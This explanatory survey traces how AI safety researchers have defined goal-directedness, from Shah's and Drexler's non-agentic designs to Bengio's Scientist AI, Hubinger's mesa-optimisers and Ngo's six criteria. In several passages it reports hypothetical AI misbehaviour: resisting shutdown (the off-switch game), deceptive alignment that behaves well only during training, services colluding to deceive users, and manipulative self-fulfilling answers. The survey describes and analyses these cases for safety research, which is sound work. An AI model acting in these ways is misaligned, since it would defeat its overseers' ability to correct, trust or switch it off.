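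The test fits the safety debate because the most worrying predictions concern behavior that nobody has seen yet. Nobody has watched Omohundro's chess robot resist being switched off, for example, but we expect it to resist because of its goal. Shah regarded the pursuit of power as a likely consequence of having a long-term goal, not as part of his definition of goal-directedness.

### A fact about the system or about our ignorance

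Shah asked how this account affects what he called the Misspecified Goal argument. According to that argument, a very intelligent AI will make long-term plans to achieve its goals, and if those goals are even slightly wrong, it will end up working against us. He saw two ways to understand the claim that such an AI "pursues a goal".

A system may in fact pursue a goal, meaning that the goal predicts its behaviour in new situations accurately and in detail. In that case the argument is fairly strong, and Shah accepted it for AI that does have goals. But people also say that something pursues a goal when they have no better way to predict it, as when they explained rain and wind by the intentions of gods.

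OpenAI Five, an AI system that plays Dota 2, shows how a better explanation of behaviour can replace one based on a goal. Someone who knows only that it plays very well will expect it to do whatever helps it win, but someone who knows that it learned by playing against itself can predict that it never came across certain tricks, such as standing still to turn invisible, and will probably handle them badly. Similarly, the idea that evolution maximises reproductive fitness is a rough guide to what animals are like, but the mathematics of natural selection also predicts how long a change will take.

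If talk of goals only reflects our ignorance, the Misspecified Goal argument is much weaker, because it depends on applying a rough default model to extreme situations, where we should be least confident in it. Shah did not think anyone would defend the argument in that form, but he suspected that people might be relying on it without noticing, because "it has a goal" is the first explanation that comes to mind for anything that does impressive things.

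He also noted that AI systems of the time were particularly bad at handling new situations, so attributing goals to them was a poor way to predict their behaviour. This is weak evidence about later systems, which may generalise much better.

### Designs that leave the long-term goal to people

Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, recalled entering the field thinking the problem was to give an AI the right utility function. Nearly everything he read assumed that a superintelligent AI would maximise such a function over the long term. Once he dropped that assumption, other designs seemed worth exploring, though he expected economic incentives to favour goal-directed systems by default.

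In the simplest of these designs, a person decides each morning what the system should do, and the system plans only until that evening. It may be very good at the day's work, but the person plans any project that lasts longer. Shah did not claim that this design was safe, and thought that very powerful planning was probably unsafe even over a single day.

Another option is imitation, in which the system learns to act as a particular person would. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who influenced Shah considerably, proposed a closely related design called an "approval-directed" agent. It estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after long thought, and takes the action with the highest estimated rating. Unlike a plain imitator, it can choose actions the overseer would approve of but would never have thought of.

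Wei Dai thought this extra freedom made approval-direction riskier than narrow imitation. Suppose the system considers a million drafts of a letter and estimates approval well for all but one in 100,000, which it rates far too highly. A search for the highest rating will pick one of these ten or so overrated drafts. An imitator that writes what the person would probably have written is unlikely to produce one.

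Shah also hoped for systems that are corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them, change them or switch them off. One version is an assistant that takes instructions in ordinary language and interprets them with common sense. If its user changes the instructions halfway through a task, it lets them, even though it will never finish the task, because it understands that people don't want it to resist. Shah thought an AI might do this by learning human norms, which are probably much easier to infer than human values.

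One can restate this as a single goal, such as following orders without doing anything that people would reliably judge to be crazy. Shah did not want this version, because if developers write that goal into a system that can maximise any function, a small mistake in the goal again becomes dangerous. He hoped instead for systems that are open to correction because of how they reason, with no utility function to get slightly wrong. He didn't know how to build one, and claimed only that nobody knew enough to rule it out.

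### Does an imitator take on the goals of the person it imitates?

Dai raised a difficulty with imitating a person who is pursuing a goal. To predict what that person would do in a situation that never came up in training, the imitator seemingly has to work out what would serve the goal, which is the same computation a goal-directed agent performs. If it can't do this, it won't generalise, and will be more like a tool than an agent.

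For example, a system might be trained on the decisions of a shop manager who is trying to increase sales. A new competitor then opens across the street, which never happened in the training data. A system that has only memorised the manager's habits will carry on as before, while one that imitates the manager well will choose a response that seems likely to protect sales. By Shah's own test, the second system looks goal-directed, because an observer who knew the goal could predict how it would respond to the new situation.

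Shah replied that people are only partly goal-directed, so a good imitation of a person will be only partly goal-directed too. He thought this was enough to justify his claim that an agent need not be fully goal-directed. He also felt that a goal borrowed from someone else is different from a goal of one's own. If Shah stops pursuing X and starts pursuing Y, and his assistant follows him, then the assistant's goal was always whatever Shah wanted rather than X itself, so it had no reason to protect X against a change of mind.

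Another commenter asked whether "the assistant" meant the trained network alone or the network together with continuing training. A network trained while Shah pursued X, then left unchanged, would probably keep pursuing X after he switched to Y. Shah agreed, and said he had been imagining something closer to a system that keeps learning from the person. This concession matters because it makes the safety of the borrowed goal depend on the training continuing and on the system having no reason to interfere with it.

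Shah thought uncertainty about what the human wants could be part of the answer, and cited the off-switch game, a simple model of a robot and a human who can turn it off. Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of benefiting the human by 10 units and a 40% chance of harming the human by 10. If the robot simply acts, the expected benefit is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the benefit is 0. But if it waits for the human to decide, and the human knows whether the action is good, the human will allow it if it is good and stop it if it is bad, for an expected benefit of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. A robot that wants what the human wants therefore has a reason not to disable the switch. It loses that reason if it becomes certain of what the human wants, and may lose it if the human often makes mistakes.

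Shah later changed his mind about the terminology. A reader argued that "do what this other agent likes" is plainly a goal, and that a definition of goal-directedness which excludes it looks ad hoc. Shah broadly agreed and would no longer say that a system with that goal is not goal-directed, but he still thought it important whether an agent's goals are its own or come from somebody else. This leaves a claim about which goals a useful AI must have, which is weaker than the claim that it could do without any.

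Newer work on corrigibility also tends to give the system goals and try to make them safe. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives an agent five utility functions, covering deference to people, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, low impact and a bounded reward for the task. He ranks them strictly, so success at the task can't make up for a loss of deference. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a version of the off-switch game where it sees only part of the situation. This is close to the approach Shah wanted to avoid, since the guarantee depends on the functions being right.

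In the discussion under *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Dai listed three advantages that goal-directed agents might have over the alternatives:

- Researchers already have a body of theory about them, and might one day use it to prove things about their safety.
- They are economically efficient without extra work.
- An agent with the right goal could avoid some human failings, such as corruption or a gradual drift in values, that affect any system which relies on people to guide it.

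Shah mostly agreed that these were advantages but was more optimistic about the alternatives. He thought an informal solution would very likely be good enough, and that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is not really efficient. On human failings, he pointed out that the right goal also has to come from people. Dai replied that it could come from idealised people, and that real people might become corrupt before they chose to defer to idealised ones. Shah accepted that a goal-directed AI could solve this problem and that it was unclear whether the other kind could. Overall, Dai thought both approaches looked about equally unpromising.

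### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler started from the AI industry instead of from a definition. He thought discussions of superintelligence had become fixed on a single powerful agent, while companies were producing a growing range of services. Drexler worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and had been circulating parts of the report since December 2016.

A service, in Drexler's sense, is a task that a system performs for a client. His main example is translation, a task that ends once the text is translated. A translation system could benefit from enormous knowledge of history, chemistry and human psychology. But if its developers optimise it for both quality and efficiency, it will spend its computing power on translating, not on planning for the future.

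Drexler called his model "comprehensive AI services", comprehensive because developing new services is itself a service. Suppose a hospital wants a system to schedule its operating theatres. One service interprets the request and asks about anything unclear, others propose and build possible designs, and others test the designs, then monitor and upgrade the finished system. Together the services can produce a system for nearly any task, so they have general intelligence as a whole, but no single component needs general abilities or a goal of its own for the world. Some of the products may be agents, such as a car that drives itself to an address.

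#### Research without a self-improving agent

Researchers had long discussed an "intelligence explosion", in which AI designs better AI, which designs better AI still. They usually pictured this as one agent rewriting itself. Drexler argued that no such agent is needed. If AI can gradually automate every human task, that includes every task in AI research. One system might design chips, another create benchmarks and another search for better network structures. Progress in each speeds up the others, although none modifies itself.

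He also separated learning from acting, which machines need not do together as people do. If 1,000 self-driving cars each cover 100 kilometres a day, their maker collects 100,000 kilometres of experience daily, which would take a single car almost three years. The maker trains a new version centrally, tests it and sends it to every car. Each car's software stays fixed while the car drives. A car that learned only from its own trips could not compete and would be harder to test.

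#### Rational agents and minds

Bostrom had warned readers not to imagine a superintelligence as a human mind, since human minds are a tiny cluster in the space of possible minds. Drexler thought the warning should go further, because mind-like systems may themselves be only a tiny part of the range of intelligent systems.

Even the economists' rational agent began as an idealised human decision-maker. Theorists removed the human values and limitations but kept the idea of one mind that guides one individual through the world. Animals evolved minds like this because they have to stay alive continuously, learn from their own experience and look after themselves. Engineers can decide separately whether a program has each of these features, and they can run it only when someone needs it, then delete it.

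#### Why a group of services need not have a utility function

A single service may well satisfy the axioms of expected utility, but Drexler, like Shah, thought this implies very little. For example, a system that acts only once cannot make inconsistent choices.

A more interesting question is what happens when many services work together. People in AI safety often assumed that a group of rational agents would amount to one larger rational agent. Drexler replied that there is no standard way to combine the utilities of several agents, and that the group need not maximise anything. An old voting paradox illustrates this. Three planning services rank plans A, B and C:

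| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three members prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each member's preferences are consistent, but the group's preferences are circular if it decides by majority vote.

Drexler considered it more fundamental that someone dealing with several agents can ask one for a plan and then ask its competitor what is wrong with the plan. Treating the group as a single agent assumes that this option doesn't exist.

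Superintelligent services might cooperate to deceive their users. Drexler thought such cooperation would be fragile if developers used many systems with different training and conflicting roles, and gave them no memory of earlier problems. If ten critics examine a deceptive proposal, and each independently has a 50% chance of going along with it, the chance that all ten do so is 1 in 1,024. But ten copies of the same critic would probably all make the same choice, so that chance would be close to 50%.

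#### Small tasks and large means

Bostrom's example of an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips shows that a modest goal can still lead to unlimited use of resources. Drexler knew of the problem and recalled Marvin Minsky making a similar point about chess in a conversation around 1990. Drexler proposed limiting the time and resources for a task as well as its subject, and penalizing the use of resources.

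Suppose having the right number of paperclips is worth 1 unit to an agent, and successive checks raise the probability of this by 8, 4, 2 and 1 percentage points, and so on. If each check uses resources worth 0.015 units, the agent makes the third check, which adds 0.02 units, but not the fourth, which would add only 0.01. Better optimisation makes the agent stop at the right point more reliably. Drexler writes that well-optimised components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

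This works only if the costs include everything the system uses. An agent that could take over other people's computers without being charged for them would regain its old incentive. Drexler's argument therefore shows that a highly intelligent system can have limited goals, which follows from Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, but developers still have to set the limits correctly.

### Objections, and Drexler's second look

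Some critics doubted that work can be divided this way. Ngo, commenting on the report in January 2019, objected that many complex tasks don't split into separate parts, because someone doing them has to keep the whole in mind. Others thought that a collection of specialised systems would be expensive to develop. Drexler answered that engineers start with components for vision, speech or planning and combine them, rather than starting with a universal system and cutting it up.

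A second objection is that limited parts can add up to a whole with long-term goals. Shah imagined a long project handled by one service that spends an hour making a plan and another that spends an hour carrying out the next step, then leaves instructions for whatever runs after it. Each service finishes within an hour, but the chain could continue for years. If the easiest way to predict what the chain does is to ask what would advance the project, the chain is goal-directed by Shah's test, even if its parts are not.

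Drexler acknowledged that there is no clear line between agents and non-agents, and that services might interact and produce agent-like behaviour nobody intended. He also expected a collection of services to drift towards preserving itself and acquiring resources, much as an economy does, because people keep and pay for software that works. He called such tendencies tropisms, after the way plants grow towards light, and denied that they amount to a will.

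Drexler did not think that services alone would make AI safe. Anyone with access to them could use them to build a dangerous agent, and he thought someone would probably build general agents unless others actively prevented it. One of his examples was a system with full internet access, trained by reinforcement learning to increase the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet on a company's shares falling and then crash a power grid.

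Drexler returned to the report in 2023, after large language models had transformed the field. He thought his abstract model fitted the new situation quite well, although the technology was unlike anything he had anticipated. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single model could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. This weakened one of his arguments, that a general agent would be much more complicated to build than a set of services. He conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people seemed likely to develop them.

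Language models also complicated Drexler's argument about goals. They supported it by showing that a system can acquire broad knowledge and skill without pursuing anything in the world. But the same model can play an agent with limited goals or one planning world conquest, depending on the prompt, which Drexler called far from reassuring. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than an equally capable arrangement of task-focused agents, and he expected the main threat to come from people who misuse AI.

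Drexler's argument about collusion also looks weaker if many of the services run on one model, since the critics may share the faults of the system they are checking. He answered that developers can make copies differ through further training and prompting, and need not let them communicate or remember. These safeguards are possible, but they depend on developers choosing to use them.

### Scientist AI

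The most ambitious recent proposal of this kind is the "Scientist AI", which the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed in February 2025. It would try to explain the world and answer questions about it, without acting in it. Later that year Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

The design has two main parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the data, and an inference system uses these theories to answer questions with probabilities. The inference system weights each theory by its probability instead of relying only on the most likely one. Suppose one theory of a disease has a probability of 70% and implies a 90% chance that a drug will work, while a rival theory has a probability of 30% and implies a 20% chance. The overall chance that the drug will work is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, or 69%.

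Bengio and his co-authors were wary of systems that imitate people or try to please them. Human writing is full of people pursuing goals, and a system that learns to continue it may learn to act on similar goals. Their Scientist AI would instead treat what people write as evidence to explain. If someone writes that they are honest, the system would accept only that they wrote it, since the claim may be false. This partly avoids Dai's objection, because the system can predict what a goal-directed person would do without being tasked with doing it.

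They also wanted to use such a system as a guardrail for ordinary AI agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm and block the action if it is too high. It helps to consider several theories when making this estimate. If the leading theory implies that an experiment is harmless, but another with a probability of 5% implies a 40% chance of disaster, the overall risk is at least 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%. A system that relied only on the leading theory would allow the experiment.

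Some of this had come up six years earlier under *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, suggested a question-answering system that never considers the effects of its own answers. If a system predicts that a bank will fail, for example, people who believe it may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. A system that is scored on accuracy and models its own influence could therefore have an incentive to give self-fulfilling answers. Byrnes argued that a system that doesn't model this influence could not manipulate anyone, though he considered it an open question how to build one.

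Another commenter in that discussion suggested logical reasoning programs as an example of AI without goals, since they only prove or disprove statements. Shah replied that this depends on how people use them. If someone asks which action would lead to the highest value of some function and then carries out the answer, the resulting behaviour is goal-directed. The same is true of a Scientist AI, since a short program could repeatedly ask it which step is most likely to achieve some aim and execute each reply. The Scientist AI might still have no goals, but the combined system would act as if it did, and users would have to decide not to build such a system.

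## Defining a goal by outside prediction or by internal search

A system that acts as if it had a goal may or may not have one, depending on the definition. Under one family of definitions, which includes Shah's test, a system has a goal if assuming so is a good way to predict its behaviour, whatever goes on inside it. Under the other, the system must contain a certain kind of process, usually a search for options that serve the goal.

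### Dennett's intentional stance

Most behavioural definitions derive from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to what the thing is made of. From the design stance, we assume it works as designed, so we can predict, without knowing any electronics, that an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and work out what such an agent would do.

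We can take the intentional stance towards anything, but it isn't always useful. If we say that a thrown stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. Dennett suggested moving to a higher stance only when it makes predictions more accurate or easier. In his view, a thing has beliefs and desires exactly when the intentional stance works well for it. This answers Shah's point that every system maximises some utility function, because treating most systems as utility maximisers is a poor way to predict what they will do.

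A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A neural network inside AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is a clearer case. It picks a move from the current position and plays well even without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

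Dennett didn't say how much better a prediction has to be, or how many errors are too many. People also take the intentional stance very readily. ELIZA, a very simple early program, imitated a psychologist by spotting keywords and rephrasing what users typed, yet users quickly became attached to it.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the intentional stance into a calculation. An observer compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. The system may be a "device", which follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs, or an "agent", which has a goal and mostly chooses actions that achieve it.

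Their test world is a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which a triangle moves one square at a time. The observer proceeds as follows:

1. **Calculate how probable the path is for a device.** The device's rule depends only on its last move and what is in the square ahead. There are 4 possible moves and 6 kinds of square, which makes 24 situations. With 4 possible responses to each, there are 4²⁴ rules, or about 280 trillion. The observer averages over all of them, allowing for occasional departures from the rule.
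2. **Calculate how probable the path is for an agent.** The goal is one of the four balloons. For each balloon, the observer works out the best moves from every square, then asks how likely the path is if the agent usually makes a best move but sometimes errs. The observer averages over the balloons and over different error rates.
3. **Compare the two.** The observer starts out thinking that an agent and a device are equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is the result of step 2 divided by the sum of both results.

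In one experiment, the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. An agent would take that path with a probability of about 1 in 82,000, and a device with a probability of about 1 in 77 million. That makes the agent explanation about 940 times better, so the observer should be 99.9% sure the triangle is an agent. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was more than 200 million times better.

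They also had the triangle make 100 random moves, much like Shah's twitching robot. Neither explanation predicted these moves well, and the observer ended up 92% sure that the triangle was a device. The four goals did not include a utility function that ranks exactly those 100 moves highest. A more general version of the method allows any goal that a computer program can specify, but gives each one a starting probability that halves with every extra bit in its description. Listing 100 moves in four possible directions takes 200 bits, so a utility function tailored to them starts with a probability of roughly 1 in 2²⁰⁰.

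The result depends on which explanations the observer considers. In another experiment, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to a different one. An observer who allows for agents that change their minds will strongly favour the agent explanation, while one who doesn't will favour the device explanation. Orseau and colleagues accepted this and described their definition as relative to an observer. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, concluded more generally that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Other researchers, including MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, have proposed numerical measures.

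The distinction between agents and devices also blurs if a device can be any program, because the program can contain a planner. Describing an agent as a device then takes only a fixed number of extra bits, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggested restoring the distinction by also counting the program's running time. Under the second family of definitions, containing a planner is what makes a device goal-directed.

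### Learned optimisers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, called a system an optimiser if it is "internally searching through a search space" for options, such as moves, plans or routes, that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". An objective that exists only in the designer's mind doesn't count. A chess program that tries out moves and scores the resulting positions is an optimiser. A bottle cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because its designer did the searching.

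Training a neural network is also a search, for weights that score well on the training objective. Most trained networks are more like the bottle cap, but training might find a network that itself predicts the results of several plans and picks the best. Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a mesa-optimiser because it is one level below the training procedure. They took "mesa" from a Greek word they gave as the opposite of "meta". They stressed that the term refers to the network itself, not a smaller agent inside it.

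#### Why training might produce a search

Training can give a network ready-made responses to particular situations, or a general ability to work out a response on the spot. Hubinger and colleagues modelled the choice with a simple formula. Suppose training can apply a total amount of optimisation *P*, and there are *N* kinds of situation that need entirely different responses. Giving the network a search ability worth *x* in each situation uses up *f(x)* of the total, and training spreads the rest evenly. Each situation then gets

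(*P* − *f(x)*) / *N* + *x*.

Suppose *P* is 1,000, and a search ability that adds 10 in each kind of situation uses 400 of it. With 10 kinds of situation, a network with only ready-made responses gets 1,000 / 10 = 100 for each, while a network that searches gets 600 / 10 + 10 = 70. With 100 kinds, the first gets 10 and the second gets 16, so search is better. The authors called this a toy model with questionable assumptions, but it shows why varied tasks might favour search.

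Training may also produce search because search is compact. A program that solves any maze can be shorter than one that lists every turn in a single long maze. If training favours simple programs, it could produce the general solver even when the network is trained on only one maze.

Other considerations favour ready-made responses over search. Some tasks don't need search, such as tic-tac-toe, where simple rules are enough for perfect play. Searching takes time, so training that penalises slow answers discourages it. Training also usually improves a network in small steps, so it may never produce a search algorithm if a partial one is useless. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that developers could make learned optimisers less likely by training separate systems on narrow tasks, as Drexler proposed.

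#### Why its objective might be the wrong one

If training does produce an optimiser, training selects the optimiser's objective only indirectly, through the behaviour it produces. Hubinger and colleagues imagined an agent that is rewarded for reaching the door in a series of mazes, where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in all of them. The agent then enters a maze with a blue door and red objects that are not doors. If it learned to reach something red, it will find its way to a red object as skilfully as it used to find doors.

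They compared this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who spread their genes, but people have objectives of their own, and some decide not to have children.

The researchers worried most about "deceptive alignment", in which a learned optimiser understands the training objective and pursues it as a means to something else. Such a system could behave perfectly during training and differently later, so an observer who inferred its goal from its behaviour during training would be wrong.

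Hubinger and colleagues raised all this as a possibility and had not observed it. They were certain that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous learned optimisers. They admitted that "optimiser" had no general, precise definition, and that researchers understood too little about the inside of neural networks to tell whether a network was searching. They were also unsure whether a system needs search to have a well-defined objective, or whether search is enough to give it one.

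### Ngo's objections

In September 2020, Ngo argued that no existing framework captured the kind of goal-directedness that matters for AI risk. He thought the intentional stance works only if we already know which goals a system is likely to have. We can guess that a chess computer "wants" to win because we know what people build chess computers for. But a neural network with a trillion weights might have very different goals, and we can't assume that our understanding of human goals applies to it, because whether it applies is one of the things a theory of agency should establish.

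The balloon experiments have this limitation, since the observer started with a list of only four goals. One commenter replied to Ngo that real goals have a special structure, such as short descriptions, so there are not that many to consider. But there could still be many goals with short descriptions, because there are about a quadrillion strings of just 50 bits.

Ngo also objected that neither utility theory nor the intentional stance allows for trying and failing. If we assume a novice chess player is perfectly rational and he leaves his queen where his opponent can take it, we have to conclude that he wanted to lose it. Orseau and colleagues had partly dealt with this. In one of their experiments, the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that it could have reached in 36, and the agent explanation was still better by a factor of nearly 100,000. But their model treats mistakes as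 random slips by an agent that knows the whole map. A player who looks only two moves ahead makes systematic mistakes, and predicting those requires some idea of how the player thinks. Ngo concluded that we need to examine a system's cognition as well as its inputs and outputs.

He therefore thought Hubinger and colleagues had made a promising start, but found it hard to say what "explicitly represented" means. Someone may spend ten years becoming a doctor, yet it is unclear whether her brain explicitly represents this objective or any other. The definition also doesn't distinguish planners such as humans from gradient descent, the usual procedure for training neural networks. Gradient descent counts as an optimiser because it searches for weights that score well on an explicit objective. But it does this through small changes that improve the score, without making plans about the world,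 and it has no reason to resist being switched off.

A commenter objected that Ngo's own alternative had much the same problem. Ngo replied that it relied on a system representing how valuable its choices are, rather than representing an objective function, but he didn't know how much of an improvement this was.

### Shimi and Campolo on behaviour

Adam Shimi, Joe Collman, Michele Campolo and Sabrina Tang had meanwhile been working together to make the behavioural approach more precise. *Toying With Goal-Directedness* (Shimi, 2020) collects their early posts.

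In one of these, Shimi argued that goal-directedness must be a property of behaviour, not internal structure. We want to know how goal-directed an AI is so that we can predict whether it will be safe and useful, and both depend only on what it does. If two systems would behave identically in every situation, rating one as more goal-directed than the other doesn't help with that prediction. A reader objected that goals cause behaviour, so caring about behaviour doesn't mean we should define goals by it. Similarly, we care about an infection because of its symptoms, but we define it by the bacteria.

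Shimi accepted most of the reader's criticisms and agreed that specifying which behaviour matters might require thinking about a system's insides. His later post *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* makes a more modest claim, that we need to understand the range of things a goal-directed system might do, and that even a purely structural definition would limit that range.

#### Focus

Shimi (2020), in *Focus*, addressed how a system can pursue a goal without achieving it. He proposed using the goal as the reward for a reinforcement-learning algorithm and running the algorithm with different amounts of resources, which produces policies ranging from clumsy to expert. A system is focused on the goal if its policy is close to one of these. A novice who loses every game of chess may still play like a program trained briefly to win, while someone who arranges the pieces in pretty patterns does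 not, even if he wins occasionally. The definition requires some minimum amount of training, since an algorithm that stops immediately hasn't learned anything about the goal.

Shah agreed that a goal-directed system need not be competent, but he doubted this definition of goal-directedness because his own test requires a system to adapt to new situations, and reinforcement learning policies at the time were terrible at that.

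#### Goals as short descriptions

In July 2020, Campolo proposed that a system has a goal if the goal provides a short description of the system's behaviour. A table that lists a move for every square of a maze needs 100 entries for a maze of 10 by 10 squares, and 10,000 for one of 100 by 100. If the moves follow no pattern, the table is their shortest description. But if they all lead to the exit, "go to the exit" describes them in a maze of any size.

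Shah pointed out that "always choose action A" is also a very short description, and he wouldn't call an agent that follows it goal-directed. Campolo agreed, and suggested this was because the agent does nothing to make sure it can keep choosing A if circumstances change, and because its "goal" concerns only its own output rather than something in the world.

Another reader asked how to measure a chess program with a 100-byte rule for recognising checkmate, 50,000 bytes of training code and a billion-byte trained network. The standard measure of description length ignores running time, so the training code counts as a short description of the network. This is a serious problem for using the measure on trained systems. The agent that learned to seek red objects also has a short description, "what you get by rewarding an agent for reaching these doors", but it refers to the design objective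 rather than the goal the agent has.

#### Five tests for a definition

Shimi, Campolo and Collman (2021), in *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*, extracted five tests from earlier writing, without necessarily endorsing them all:

- The definition must not count every possible utility function as a goal.
- The more goal-directed a system is, the better its goal should predict its behaviour compared with a mechanical explanation.
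- More goal-directed systems should adapt better to changes in their environment. Psychologists draw a similar contrast between goal-directed behaviour and habits, which take less effort but are inflexible.
- More goal-directed systems should take account of longer timescales. This requirement comes mostly from AI safety, and Dennett would count a system that considers only the near future.
- A system needs only a minimal ability to achieve its goal, but a more goal-directed one should move towards it more efficiently.

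The intentional stance did fairly well on these tests but was too vague. The authors thought two formal proposals especially promising. One was to apply the stance using simple utility functions, as Fernandez had suggested and Orseau and colleagues had tried. The other, from Kosoy, was to measure a policy's goal-directed intelligence by how hard it is to match. Suppose it takes 300 bits to describe a goal and some starting beliefs, and at least 1,000 bits to describe any policy that achieves the goal as well as the one being measured. That policy then has a goal-directed intelligence of at least 700 bits. This measure ties goal-directedness closely to success, whereas Shimi's idea of focus had tried to separate the two.

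Shah, who commented on a draft, thought the section on prediction was a reasonable account of what people mean by goals but doubted that the resulting definition would reveal much about AI risk. Ngo made a related criticism after publication. Researchers can use a definition to predict an existing system's next actions from its past behavior, or to predict what future systems will be like from how developers train them. Ngo thought the second use was more important because nobody had a human-level AI to observe, a deceptive one might hide its goals, and developers who found a dangerous goal would need to know how training had produced it. Shimi wanted to settle on a definition before studying training. Ngo replied that researchers would have to do both together, adjusting the definition as they found examples and counterexamples.

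### The definitions applied to a delivery robot

Suppose a hospital has a robot that carries blood samples to the lab. Its makers used a route planner to find the shortest way to the lab from every junction in the building, and stored the results in a table. The robot looks up each turn as it drives and does no planning of its own.

The robot is goal-directed from the intentional stance, because "it wants to get to the lab" predicts its route from any starting point and is much easier to use than the table. The method of Orseau and colleagues will probably also classify it as goal-directed. If the robot passes ten junctions with four options at each, an observer who knows nothing about the table gives the correct sequence a chance of about 1 in a million, whereas an observer who assumes the goal can predict nearly every turn. The robot is also highly focused in Shimi's sense, since reinforcement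 learning with the lab as its goal would lead to much the same choices. It passes Campolo's test too, because "take the shortest route to the lab" describes the whole table.

By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, however, the robot is not an optimiser. The planner its makers used was one, but the robot is like the bottle cap. If the makers installed the planner in the robot, the robot would become an optimiser, even though its route would stay the same.

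A later causal definition, quoted in *Discovering Agents*, counts a system as an agent if it would adapt its behaviour when its actions had different effects. If someone changes a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent, as do the robot and its makers.

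Now suppose builders close a corridor. The robot with the planner takes a detour. The robot with the table, like the table player in Shah's tic-tac-toe example, carries on as before, so it drives up to the barrier and stays there. The longer it stays, the more evidence there is that it is a device. An observer who relies on behaviour learns of this difference only once the corridor is closed. An engineer who can read the robot's program could have predicted it, but in 2020 nobody could read a large neural network that way.

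## Ngo's six graded criteria for goal-directedness

Ngo's own definition would distinguish the two delivery robots before anyone closed the corridor, because it describes how a system thinks. In his September 2020 argument about AI risk, he wrote that goal-directedness, like intelligence, involves applying a range of abilities. He listed six that a goal-directed system has in addition to intelligence: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. A system can have each of them to any degree. A system with a high degree of all six has what Ngo called agency, and can work out that power would serve its goals and then pursue it. He considered the list a good starting point, but not precise or complete.

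### Why the criteria describe thinking, and why they come in degrees

Ngo had objected that behavioural definitions cannot deal with systems that try and fail. Suppose a program that plans routes for a delivery van sends it into a traffic jam. The program may have considered only one route, or considered several but gave no weight to arriving on time, or made a good plan at dawn that it could not change when the jam formed. The van is late in every case, but the cause affects what will happen tomorrow, so it helps to know how the program reached its decision.

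A list of abilities also suits Ngo's aim of predicting future systems from their training, since researchers can ask whether a given kind of training is likely to produce abilities such as making long plans or caring about distant events.

Ngo treated each ability as a spectrum because familiar systems fall in the middle. People plan some things carefully and others not at all, so the question of whether they are planners has no yes-or-no answer. A system can score very high on one of the six spectra and very low on another, so it can be less than fully agentic in many ways.

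Ngo's criteria matter to researchers who want to make AI less agentic. One method, quantilisation, ranks a set of ordinary actions by how well they serve the goal and picks one at random from, say, the top tenth, instead of searching for the best possible action. Ngo thought unclear concepts had held back such work. His list gives designers more specific things to reduce, such as the length of a system's plans.

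### Self-awareness and planning

A system is self-aware, in Ngo's sense, if it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. The definition doesn't mention consciousness or feelings. A cleaning robot has a little self-awareness if its map shows where it is. A highly self-aware system would know which computers it runs on, who can switch them off, and how those people are likely to react to what it does.

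Ngo thought that even a very capable system might have almost no self-awareness. An AI trained on abstract data that isn't written from any point of view could develop a sophisticated model of the world that leaves out itself and its own outputs. He suggested that an advanced language model or physics model might be like this. A physics model could predict the planets' paths centuries ahead without representing the computer it runs on. One reader replied that a system that learns by experiment will keep encountering the results of its own actions, and so will probably learn to model itself. This means Ngo's example works best for systems that only predict.

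Self-awareness is the most unusual item on the list. When Shimi, Campolo and Collman reviewed the literature, they found nobody else who made it a condition of goal-directedness, and they left it out of their five tests. A chess program can pursue checkmate without a model of itself. Self-awareness is more clearly relevant to agency, since a system can hardly plan to stop people switching it off if its model of the world doesn't include itself.

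Planning means considering a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones. A system with ten options at each step has 1,000 possible three-step plans and 10 billion possible ten-step plans. A weak planner looks at a few short sequences, while a strong one finds good long ones without checking every possibility.

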